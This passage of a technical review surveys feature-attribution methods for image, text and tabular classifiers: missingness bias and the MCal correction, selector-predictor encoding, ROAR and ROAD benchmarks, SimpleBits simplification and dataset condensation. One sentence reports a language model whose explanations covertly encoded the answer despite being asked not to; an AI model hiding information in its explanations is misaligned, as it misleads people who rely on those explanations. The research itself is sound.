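Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, and dropping the tokens improved ViT-S further. When Jain and colleagues trained the models on images with half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions became much more stable under masking, while ViT-S's hardly changed in stability.

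In another experiment, they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models' answers about the other objects changed. This resembles a test for shortcuts, since a model might report skis partly because it recognises a skier. The convolutional network's answers changed more often than the transformer's. Without comparing the two models, a researcher could easily have attributed all of these changes to reliance on people.

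The bias also affects LIME, an attribution method that masks many random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight mask colours. For ResNet-50, the highest-scoring regions under any two colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen ones. For ViT-S, the tokens for masked regions were dropped, so there was no colour to vary and the overlap was perfect.

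A more informative test removed the highest-scoring regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, using the model's own LIME scores changed no more predictions than using scores from a second ResNet-50, scores from the ViT-S transformer or a random ranking. On ViT-S, using the model's own scores changed the most predictions, followed by those of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start, while the ResNet-50 scores and the random ranking had little effect. LIME had thus found regions that mattered to that particular ViT-S, but on ResNet-50 the test could not distinguish good scores from bad ones.

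### Measuring the shift

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. Let *p*_c be the share of clean inputs that it assigns to class *c*, and *q*_c the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

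bias = Σ_c *q*_c ln(*q*_c / *p*_c).

It is zero if the shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 clean brain scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it labels 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". The bias is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193.

The formula uses only totals, so opposite changes cancel. If masking changes 30 predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and 30 from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias is zero even though 60 predictions have changed.

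The formula also counts some changes that are not missingness bias as defined above. Suppose the mask covers the tumour in 30 of the 50 positive scans, and the classifier predicts "healthy" for those 30 because nothing abnormal is left. The totals are again 20 and 80, so the formula again gives 0.193, even though the mask has removed real evidence.

### Correcting the outputs

Blacking out patches of an image can change the predictions of transformers too, even when the patches are irrelevant. Sridhar and colleagues describe a scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as showing a tumour. The model gave the same answer when only part of the relevant region was visible. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. Across scans, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when the researchers did not mask the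 central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its output. Let *z* be the list of raw scores, or logits, that the classifier computes for the classes before converting them to confidences. MCal replaces *z* with

*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*,

where *W* is a square table of weights and *b* a list of constants. For four classes, that is 20 adjustable numbers. To find them, the training procedure takes pairs of a clean input *x* and a masked version *x*′, and minimises the average of

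CrossEntropy(*R*(*f*(*x*′)), predicted class of *f*(*x*)).

Cross-entropy is small when the corrected output for the masked input gives high confidence to the class that the original model predicted for the clean input. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Training took at most five seconds in the runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets, using ViT-B16 for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for text and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. The images were brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue slides. The text consisted of questions from two medical exam collections, and the tables covered intensive-care records, breast cancer and fetal heart monitoring. Masking replaced parts of images with black patches, words with a made-up placeholder word and table entries with average values.

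MCal often reduced the measured bias more than fine-tuning the whole model on masked inputs, although fine-tuning did better on the brain scans, where it reduced the bias to 0.0007. MCal had an advantage in this comparison because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each masking rate (16 rates for images, ten for text and tables) but fine-tuned a single model for all rates. When MCal used a single correction for all rates, it usually did worse than fine-tuning.

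Results were inconsistent when the replacement for masked inputs was changed to the average colour for images or when masked words were deleted from text. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values even increased the bias on the breast cancer and fetal heart data, so a model that supports missing values does not necessarily treat them neutrally.

The corrected classifiers were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate, on both clean and masked inputs. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP (another attribution method based on masking) ranked highest also preserved more of the corrected model's confidence.

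### When the mask hides the decisive evidence

MCal's training target is always the prediction for the clean input, even if the mask covers the whole tumour. The correction receives only the class scores, not which patches are missing. At best, it learns how likely each clean prediction is, given the scores for the masked input. That is a reasonable way to estimate what the classifier would have predicted on the full scan, but attribution requires knowing what the classifier does without the missing part.

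A toy classifier shows how much these can differ. Let *t* be 1 if a tumour is visible and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be 1 if a hospital tag is visible and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts "tumour" when its score, −1 + 4*t* + 0.1*g*, is above zero. Half the patients have both a tumour and a tag, and the other half have neither. Masking sets a feature to zero, which is a neutral replacement in this model. Each feature is masked independently with probability one half.

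With two classes and the score for "healthy" fixed at zero, MCal can multiply the tumour score by one number and add another. Multiplying by 100 and adding 98.6 fits MCal's training target very well.

| Visible | Original score | Original answer | Corrected score | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and tag | 3.1 | tumour | 408.6 | tumour |
| Tumour only | 3.0 | tumour | 398.6 | tumour |
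| Tag only | −0.9 | healthy | 8.6 | tumour |
| Neither | −1.0 | healthy | −1.4 | healthy |

The tag never causes the original classifier to answer "tumour". It does cause the corrected classifier to give that answer, with almost complete confidence, because the correction magnified a difference of 0.1 that happened to predict the clean answer. By the formula, the bias falls from 0.131 to 0.032. The original 0.131 came entirely from lost evidence, since the stand-in was neutral, and the bias fell because the correction turned an irrelevant tag into a shortcut.

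This example is deliberately extreme. A penalty on large weights, which Sridhar and colleagues recommend when overfitting is a risk, would limit the magnification, as would a short training run, but neither would change the target. In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, correction increased the LIME score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about the side effects of a drug that can cause it. The word is medically relevant, but this doesn't show that the uncorrected model relied on it, and Sridhar and colleagues call for expert validation and further tests.

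Scores calculated with MCal describe the corrected model, so someone looking for shortcuts should also calculate them for the original model. A cue that appears in only one set of scores is a possible shortcut, which they should check by changing that cue in an otherwise complete input. Where experts have outlined the tumours, they could also fit the correction only on masks that leave the outlined region visible. The clean prediction is then a much better target, because the main evidence for it is still there.

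### One pixel is enough to encode a digit

A mask can also affect the prediction through its location. If an algorithm uses the whole input to choose what to keep, the choice itself can reveal the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the full input and chooses a few features to keep, and a predictor predicts the class from the masked input. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions and for keeping few features.

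Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits. The selector can identify the digit from the full picture and then keep only the first pixel of the top row for a zero, the second for a one, and so on. The predictor can then identify the digit from the position of the remaining pixel alone, even if that pixel is plain background.

Jethani and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Suppose there are *K* classes and *D* features, each of which can be kept or masked. If the input fully determines the class, *K* ≤ *D*, and the training penalty rises with the number of features kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. The proof assigns a different feature to each class, as in the digit example. With more features and more complicated masks, the selector can also convey degrees of uncertainty.

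Jethani and colleagues found that L2X, one of the methods they tested, reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per picture. To see how much the pixel values contributed, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures in which every pixel had an even chance of being masked. Because random masks are unrelated to the digit, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from which pixel L2X selected. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X selected was 11.4 per cent, close to guessing among ten digits.

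The same problem can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best basis for predicting a patient's risk, and when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can keep the scan or the X-ray accordingly, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, although it mattered for every patient. An explanation could also omit a hospital tag that determined which part of an X-ray a classifier used.

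Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks, so the predictor can't learn to read the selector's masks as a code for the label. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8 per cent with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

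### Removing pixels and retraining

A model retrained on masked inputs has seen the replacement pixels during training, but it can also learn from the mask's shape. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which uses this kind of retraining to compare attribution methods. ROAR takes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in every training and test picture, replaces them with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The larger the drop in accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be.

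Retraining a network on masked pictures helps separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of missing information. A ResNet-50 had 76.68 per cent accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the first drop was therefore due to unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

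By this test, the basic attribution methods Hooker and colleagues tried, including integrated gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine scores from several noisy copies of a picture did much better. They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a cue is removed.

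*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how the mask's shape can mislead ROAR. The task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat patch. The new network can still answer correctly from the patch's position. Accuracy doesn't drop, so ROAR gives a low score to a method that found the right pixels.

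They then tested real masks from several attribution methods on CIFAR-10. A network given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one method, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour) and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together. Because the result looks less unusual than a flat patch, ROAD also skips the retraining. Rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, compared with 0.15 for flat patches. Skipping retraining cut the time needed to evaluate one attribution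 method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Rong and colleagues also checked whether attribution methods ranked the same when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first instead of the highest-scoring ones. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with flat patches and retraining, and 0.61 with the neighbour averages, so hiding the mask removed much of the inconsistency but not all of it.

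Even a well-hidden mask removes more information if its pixels are grouped together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed scattered random pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used information about a model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better attribution.

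Blurring the score maps from several attribution methods makes the selected pixels clump together. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. A good result on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method has found what the original model uses.

### Selecting evidence for a known answer

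Random masks prevent a selector and a predictor from developing a shared arbitrary code, but a selector can still leave out evidence against the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note stating that a patient "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the chance of readmission might be 55 per cent. An attribution method that looks for evidence of readmission may give "denies" a low score, and a reader who sees only the high-scoring words "chest pain" might put the chance at 80 per cent. This error can occur without an unfamiliar stand-in or a secret code, because chest pain does suggest a higher risk.

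If the method uses the true label to choose words, those words can appear to predict the label better than the whole note does. Using the model's predicted class instead prevents this on average, but can still make that prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose methods that compare the probabilities of all classes before and after masking, and favour selections that keep them close. By that standard, hiding "denies" is a mistake because it moves the estimate from 55 to 80 per cent.

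Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks selections that contain hidden information about the label below those that don't. They developed STRIPE-X, a score that does. When they asked a language model to explain the sentiment of texts without encoding the answer in its choice of words, they found using STRIPE-X that the model's explanations still encoded the answer.

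## Generating a simpler input with SimpleBits

Masking leaves a gap, and whatever fills it can change the prediction. SimpleBits, a method from 2022, avoids this by generating a whole new picture that resembles the original but contains less information. It can dull colours, smooth textures or fade the background, rather than only cut out regions. Users don't have to specify in advance what to remove, because an optimisation procedure determines this by weighing the number of bits needed to encode the picture against a classifier's performance.

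### Counting the bits in a picture

A generative model of images assigns a probability to every possible picture. An ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an outcome of probability *p*, so likely outcomes get short codes. For a picture *x* with *D* pixel values,

bits per dimension = −log₂ *p*(*x*) / *D*.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Without compression, each value takes eight bits, so the picture takes 24,576 bits. At one bit per dimension, it takes 3,072 bits.

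Some generative models predict each pixel from the ones before it, and they need fewer bits for simple pictures because the pixels are easier to predict. In a clear sky, the next pixel is usually the same blue as the last. If the model gives the correct value a probability of one half, encoding that value takes one bit. In a picture of gravel, the next pixel could be almost anything, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 values needs eight bits.

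SimpleBits uses Glow, a generative model that converts a picture into random-looking numbers through a series of reversible steps. Glow calculates the picture's probability from those numbers and from how much the steps stretch the space around the picture. The Glow model used in SimpleBits was trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. In the SimpleBits experiments, the bit counts of two other kinds of generative model also tracked visual complexity.

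Later work supports this. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the probability that various models gave them, and compared the rankings with the size of each photograph as a JPEG file. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT. The training data explain little of the pattern. When Lu and colleagues trained Glow on only the picture that the full model found most complex, it still ranked the test photographs much as the full model did (0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training), though PixelCNN++ did not (0.13). Researchers do not yet know why so many kinds of network behave like this. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models gave their highest probabilities to blurry or cartoon-like pictures, although they had never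 seen a cartoon in training.

The bit count depends so little on the training data that SimpleBits can use a generative model trained on other pictures. But the count measures how predictable the pixels are, which is not always what a person means by simple. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns fewer bits to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test photographs. Lu and colleagues reversed this order by adding noise that raised the variance of the house-number pixels by less than 0.1%. A barely visible grain from one hospital's scanner could therefore take more bits to encode than a large white label.

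### Minimal-entropy images and frequency filters

Before SimpleBits, Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020) looked for the least informative picture that a classifier still gets right. In *Laconic Image Classification*, they simplified photographs in three fixed ways, by reducing the number of colours, lowering the resolution or cropping. They estimated a picture's information content, or entropy, from its size as a losslessly compressed PNG file. Their search simplifies the picture in small steps while the label stays correct, and ends with what they call a minimal-entropy positive image.

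A network might label an almost blank picture correctly by chance. To exclude such cases, Carrasco and colleagues required the network to correctly classify every picture on the path from the original to the final one. If the network misclassifies a picture of a dog partway along the path, the final grey square doesn't count, even if the network labels it "dog".

They tested four networks of that time on 300 photographs from 20 everyday classes. The best one, SE-ResNet-50, needed on average 2 to 6 per cent of the original information. People needed a little over half as much as it did when the colours or the resolution were reduced, but 43 per cent more when the picture was cropped. The comparison is rough, because the people started from a single central pixel and added information until they were ready to answer, whereas the networks started from the full picture.

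Carrasco and colleagues combined all three reductions to find minimal images for SE-ResNet-50. The other networks recognised only 1, 2 and 12 per cent of these images, while people recognised 74 per cent. Most of the images were therefore specific to one network but still showed something recognisable to people, unlike the one-word questions left by input reduction. The search was greedy, so a different sequence of reductions might have produced a different image.

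Filtering out spatial frequencies is another fixed way to simplify a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones fine detail. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) describes a network that still recognised 94 per cent of container ships when only the most important 1 per cent of frequencies remained. That figure alone would be misleading, because the network also labelled 64 per cent of the pictures of other things as container ships. The study treats this combination as the sign of a shortcut. It may well be one, but the false alarms could also come partly from missingness bias, if the network tends to label heavily filtered pictures of any kind as container ships.

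Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a faster search for such frequencies and found these shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. Most corresponded to textures. The shortcuts helped the models recognize objects in unfamiliar test pictures that kept the objects' original texture, but hindered them on renditions, such as drawings, that did not.

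### Training a simplifier with the classifier

SimpleBits replaces these fixed operations with a second neural network, the simplifier, which takes a picture and outputs another of the same size. In the first version of the method, the simplifier and the classifier learn together. For each batch of training pictures *x* with labels *y*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The simplifier turns *x* into simplified pictures *x*ₛ, and Glow calculates how many bits these need.
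2. The classifier *f* takes one trial training step on *x*ₛ and the correct labels. The result is a slightly changed classifier, *f*′.
3. The procedure measures how well *f*′ classifies the original pictures, and how well *f* and *f*′ classify the simplified ones.
4. It combines these measurements with the bit count in a single loss, whose gradient shows how to adjust the simplifier.

With ℓ for the classification loss, which is large when the classifier has little confidence in the correct label, the combined loss is

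10 ℓ(*f*′(*x*), *y*) + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₛ), *y*) + ℓ(*f*′(*x*ₛ), *y*) + λ · bits(*x*ₛ).

The weight λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes information in the simplified images. When λ is zero, nothing in the loss favors changing the images. As λ rises, they become smoother and contain less.

Without the trial step, the simplifier would only have to produce simplified pictures that the classifier gets right. Because it sees the whole original, it could do this by signaling the class with a code, like the single-pixel code that Jethani and colleagues found. For example, it might output a plain black square for every cat and a plain white one for every dog. The classifier would be right every time, and the squares would take almost no bits to encode.

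The first term of the loss guards against this. A classifier that trains on black and white squares learns nothing that helps it with real cats, so *f*′ does badly on the originals and the loss rises. The gradient passes back through the trial step, a technique called unrolling, so the simplifier's updates reflect how a change to a picture would affect what the classifier learns from it. The developers gave this term ten times the weight of the other two. They also applied the bit penalty only to pictures whose loss under *f*′ was 0.1 or less, which corresponds to a confidence of at least about 0.90 in the correct label.

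Four composite datasets with distractors tested whether the simplifier removes irrelevant content. In one, a picture of a piece of clothing stood beside a handwritten digit, and only the digit determined the label. In another, noise covered the digits. A third had horizontal or vertical stripes across ordinary photographs, and the label was the direction of the stripes, so the photograph was the distractor. The simplifier removed the distractors without any information about where they were or what they looked like.

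They then used ordinary image datasets, including MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). After the joint training, they trained a classifier on the simplified pictures and tested it on unsimplified ones. Accuracy fell as the pictures became simpler, and the trade-off was more pronounced for the more complex datasets. With normal training, the architecture they used reaches 91.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. The simplified pictures also took up less space as PNG files, so the savings did not depend on measuring size with Glow.

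The baselines were three ways of saving bits that need less compute: Gaussian blur of varying strength, JPEG compression at varying quality, and a simplifier trained to cut bits while keeping squared error (the average squared difference from the original pixel values) low. At the same number of bits per dimension, all three preserved less accuracy than SimpleBits, as one would hope, since none of them uses the labels. Blur removes a thin stripe whether or not the stripe decides the class, and squared error penalizes losing a large background more than losing a small digit. The comparison supports the claim that the simplified pictures keep information relevant to the task, but it doesn't show whether a developer would want the classifier to use that kind of information.

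### One picture per class

Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, produces a few synthetic pictures that can replace a whole training set. The usual method adjusts the synthetic pictures until a network's gradients on them point in nearly the same direction as its gradients on real pictures. The second version of SimpleBits adds the bit penalty to the loss. The condensed pictures became visibly smoother with almost no drop in accuracy, even with only one picture per class.

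SimpleBits also produced condensed pictures that served as reminders of earlier tasks for a network that learned SVHN, then MNIST, then another set of digits. The network forgot much of the earlier tasks without reminders, but its accuracy held up with them, even when they had about a ninth of the usual bits per dimension.

With only one picture per class, a person can inspect the whole set, which is attractive in medicine. The developers recognised known radiologic features in chest radiographs condensed for two labels, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the patient's gender. In an upright patient, fluid collects at the bottom of the chest and whitens the base of the lung. Men's and women's chests also differ on average in size and shape. Seeing such a feature in the condensed picture is reassuring but doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a hospital tag could have contributed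 to the same label and been lost in the condensation.

There is now good evidence that condensation changes the balance between cues. In *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 95 per cent of the examples of each handwritten digit a colour characteristic of that digit, then tested on digits with random colours. With normal training, this planted shortcut lowered the network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When they condensed the same data to ten pictures per digit and trained on those, the shortcut lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. All three condensation methods they tried had this effect, including one that matches gradients. Someone who saw the condensed digits would conclude that colour dominates, which is far from true of a normally trained network.

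When Cui and colleagues tied each CIFAR-10 class to a type of corruption, such as noise or blur, condensation instead weakened the shortcut. They attribute this to the method blending many pictures into one, so that noise cancels out. A condensed picture can therefore exaggerate a cue or hide one that a normally trained network uses. Cui and colleagues partly corrected such distortions by giving less weight to typical examples during condensation, which in one case raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 23.8 to 91.5 per cent. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) also finds that a condensed dataset can encode stronger spurious correlations than the full one, and proposes another remedy.

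The bit penalty probably makes the first problem worse, since a solid colour takes fewer bits to encode than almost anything else a picture can contain. Neither study tested this.

Condensation is easier to interpret when most of the model stays fixed. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) took large vision models that had already learned their features without labels and trained only a final linear classifier on top. They looked for one picture per class whose gradients for that classifier matched those of the real data. With DINO-v2 as the vision model, a classifier trained on these 1,000 pictures reached 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83 per cent when trained on the full 1.3 million. The pictures looked different for each model and, according to Cazenavette and colleagues, help predict whether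 a model is sensitive to spurious correlations. Condensation could not have altered the features, because the models had already learned them, but it can still give a misleading idea of how much weight a classifier trained on all the data would put on each feature.

### Simplifying a picture for a finished classifier

The third version of SimpleBits is for developers who want to know why a finished classifier got a particular picture wrong. It makes the classifier partly "forget" what it has learned, then generates a simple picture containing the information that would help restore the original prediction.

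To simulate forgetting, the procedure shrinks the classifier's weights by multiplying them by a factor between 0.8 and 0.95. The weakened classifier gives a somewhat different prediction for the original picture. A gradient shows which weights, if partly restored, would bring back the old prediction. The procedure repeats the calculation for the simplified picture, still using the old prediction for the original as the target. If the two gradients point in the same direction in every layer, the classifier needs the same weights to give that prediction for both pictures.

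The loss has three parts: the mismatch between the gradients, the difference between the predictions for the two pictures, and λ times the number of bits. The first part includes only gradients that indicate a weight whose recovery would help with the original picture. The second part is measured on both the intact and the weakened classifier, so a picture that only produces the right label isn't enough. The search changes Glow's internal code for the picture instead of the pixels. It also applies the loss to blends between the original and the simplified code, because otherwise the optimisation sometimes failed to recover relevant information it had lost.

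This version does not require a correct prediction, and the developers used it on CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier had misclassified. For each of the six they show in detail, they guessed the cause of the mistake from the simplified picture and edited the original photograph accordingly. The edits removed some black dots, the top of a tree, a fine texture, a circle and, in two photographs, the colour. After the edits, the classifier predicted the correct class for all six.

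This is better evidence than a picture that only looks plausible, because the guess could have failed. It shows that the classifier's mistake depended on the feature that the edit removed, at least in that photograph. It doesn't show that black dots generally cause mistakes, or how often the method leads to a correct guess, since the six examples were chosen because they succeeded. Removing the colour from a photograph is also a drastic edit, and a classifier near the boundary between two classes may change its answer for several reasons. A fairer trial would give some people the simplified pictures and others a heatmap, then edit the photographs to test each person's first guess and count how many were right in each group.

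The developers compared their pictures with two kinds of heatmap and judged that SimpleBits revealed more. They are clearly right in one respect, because a simplified picture that keeps a reddish blur and loses the outline at least suggests what mattered about a region, which a heatmap does not.

### Red cars and blue planes

The evidence about spurious features comes from the version of SimpleBits that trains the simplifier and classifier together. The developers selected simplified CIFAR-10 images that seemed to show a suspicious cue and arranged them by predicted class.

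| Predicted class | Cue in the simplified pictures |
|---|---|
| Car | Red texture |
| Plane | Blue colour |
| Horse | Red-brown texture |
| Ship | Dark lower half, bright upper half |

The examples for each class include both correct and incorrect predictions. The incorrect ones are more interesting, because if the classifier predicts "car" for a photograph of something else, a red texture in the simplified image is hard to explain as part of a car. Because the examples were selected, they don't show what share of red objects the classifier mistakes for cars, or whether it makes fewer mistakes when the red is removed. The developers offer the cues only as a starting point for finding out whether normally trained classifiers use them too.

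A classifier trained with a simplifier may rely on different cues from a normally trained one, because it learns partly from pictures that have already lost the details that take many bits to encode. If the outline of a car takes many bits and a patch of red takes few, then as λ rises the classifier gets less practice with outlines and more with red. It may then rely on a cue that it would have used only slightly, or not at all, after normal training. To check whether a normally trained classifier relies on colour, one has to change the colour of some cars and test that classifier on them.

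The tests with distractors show little about how SimpleBits treats shortcuts, because their distractors were mostly uninformative. The piece of clothing next to a digit is unrelated to the label, so removing it saves bits without reducing accuracy. A shortcut, however, predicts the label. If a tag appears on nine in ten pneumonia films, removing it may reduce accuracy, so the simplifier might keep the tag and even remove the lung. A more relevant test would use pictures with two informative cues, such as Shah and colleagues' joined pictures of digits and vehicles, and check whether the simplified pictures preserve the cue that the classifier uses.

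### The cheapest sufficient cue

When either of two cues is enough for the prediction, the bit penalty favours whichever takes fewer bits to encode. For example, the cow classifier reaches a confidence of 0.88 with either the cow or the grass alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a blank picture takes 100 bits and the cow adds 500. Grass with visible blades adds 1,500 bits, while an out-of-focus meadow, a smooth green area, adds 50. The loss is −ln(confidence in "cow") plus λ times the number of bits, with λ = 0.001.

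| Content kept | −ln(confidence) | Bits, detailed grass | Total loss | Bits, smooth green | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and background | 0.00 | 2,100 | 2.10 | 650 | 0.65 |
| Cow only | 0.13 | 600 | 0.73 | 600 | 0.73 |
| Background only | 0.13 | 1,600 | 1.73 | 150 | **0.28** |
| Neither | 4.02 | 100 | 4.12 | 100 | 4.12 |

If the grass is detailed, the best simplified picture shows only the cow (0.73). If the background is smooth green, the best picture shows only the background (0.28), and a developer might conclude that the classifier ignores cows. But the classifier is the same in both cases and gives the cow and the background equal weight.

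In principle, running the method with several values of λ can distinguish a classifier that uses both cues from one that gives no weight to grass. If the classifier uses both and the grass is detailed, both cues stay once λ is below about 0.00008, because the bits saved by removing the grass no longer make up for the lost confidence. If it gives no weight to grass, the method removes the grass at any positive λ. But if each cue alone gave a confidence of 0.9997, λ would have to be below about 0.0000002 for both to stay, and optimisation of real pictures is unlikely to be that precise. Erasing the first cue from the original and running the method again would be more practical, much as the search for sufficient input subsets masks each subset it finds and looks for another.

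There is some evidence that networks also tend to use simple cues, so the cue that takes the fewest bits to encode may well be the one that the classifier learned. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, form, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. Three quite different architectures relied on colour by far the most, and two of them ignored everything else. When colour was not available as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to the cues' Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of each. Colour often takes few bits per dimension to encode too, so the two kinds of simplicity would probably agree here.

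They measure different things, though, and can come apart. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also count bits, but theirs describe the classifier's rule and the labels it gets wrong or is unsure about. For a rule *p* and *N* training examples, the total is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × (average bits per label under *p*).

A rule that takes many bits to describe reduces the total number of bits only if there are enough examples for the bits it saves on each label to make up for its length. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, and a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The colour rule takes fewer bits in total up to 3,000 examples, and the shape rule takes fewer after that.

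Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that carried two spurious cues, colour and a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. The watermark was drawn from a bank of random patterns, and a network could use it only by memorising them. With little data, the networks relied on colour. In a separate set-up, they relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark with a great deal of data. Across the configurations, the theory's predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. These tasks are small and artificial, with cleanly separated cues, and Marty and colleagues expect networks to blend cues in more realistic tasks.

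The two counts give different results for the watermark. It takes up a single column, so it probably adds fewer bits to the picture than the digit does, but the rule for using it is long. A network trained on an intermediate amount of data ignores the watermark. The joint form of SimpleBits would still push the simplifier to erase the digit and keep the column, which might lead the classifier to learn a shortcut that normal training would have avoided. The third version of SimpleBits protects better against this mistake, because a finished classifier that ignores the watermark would change its prediction if the digit disappeared.

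## Training on the reduced inputs to see what the data allow

When a classifier gives the right label to a fragment, it may have learned a pattern that predicts the label throughout the dataset, or it may just be overconfident about fragments, as the question-answering model was about "did". The output looks the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to train a new model to tell them apart. The experimenter reduces every training and test example to a fragment, trains the new model on the training fragments with the correct labels, and measures its accuracy on the test fragments. If its accuracy is high, fragments selected this way predict the label in this dataset.

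### Fifty-one pixels of a photograph

Carter and colleagues ran this test in their study of overinterpretation, their word for a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They started with three convolutional networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For images that the networks classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, an average of 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to keep the confidence at or above that level.

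For the retraining, they kept 5 per cent of each image, or about 51 pixels, and set the rest to the average colour. The kept pixels were the last ones left in backward selection, which aimed to preserve the network's confidence in its predicted class. Selecting for the true class would have revealed the correct class on images that the network got wrong. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using the faster gradient search and keeping 10 per cent of the pixels. For comparison, they also kept the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

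| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) | ResNet50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Full images | Selected pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 73.9 | 45.1 |
| Full images | Random pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
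| Random pixels | Random pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 55.7 |

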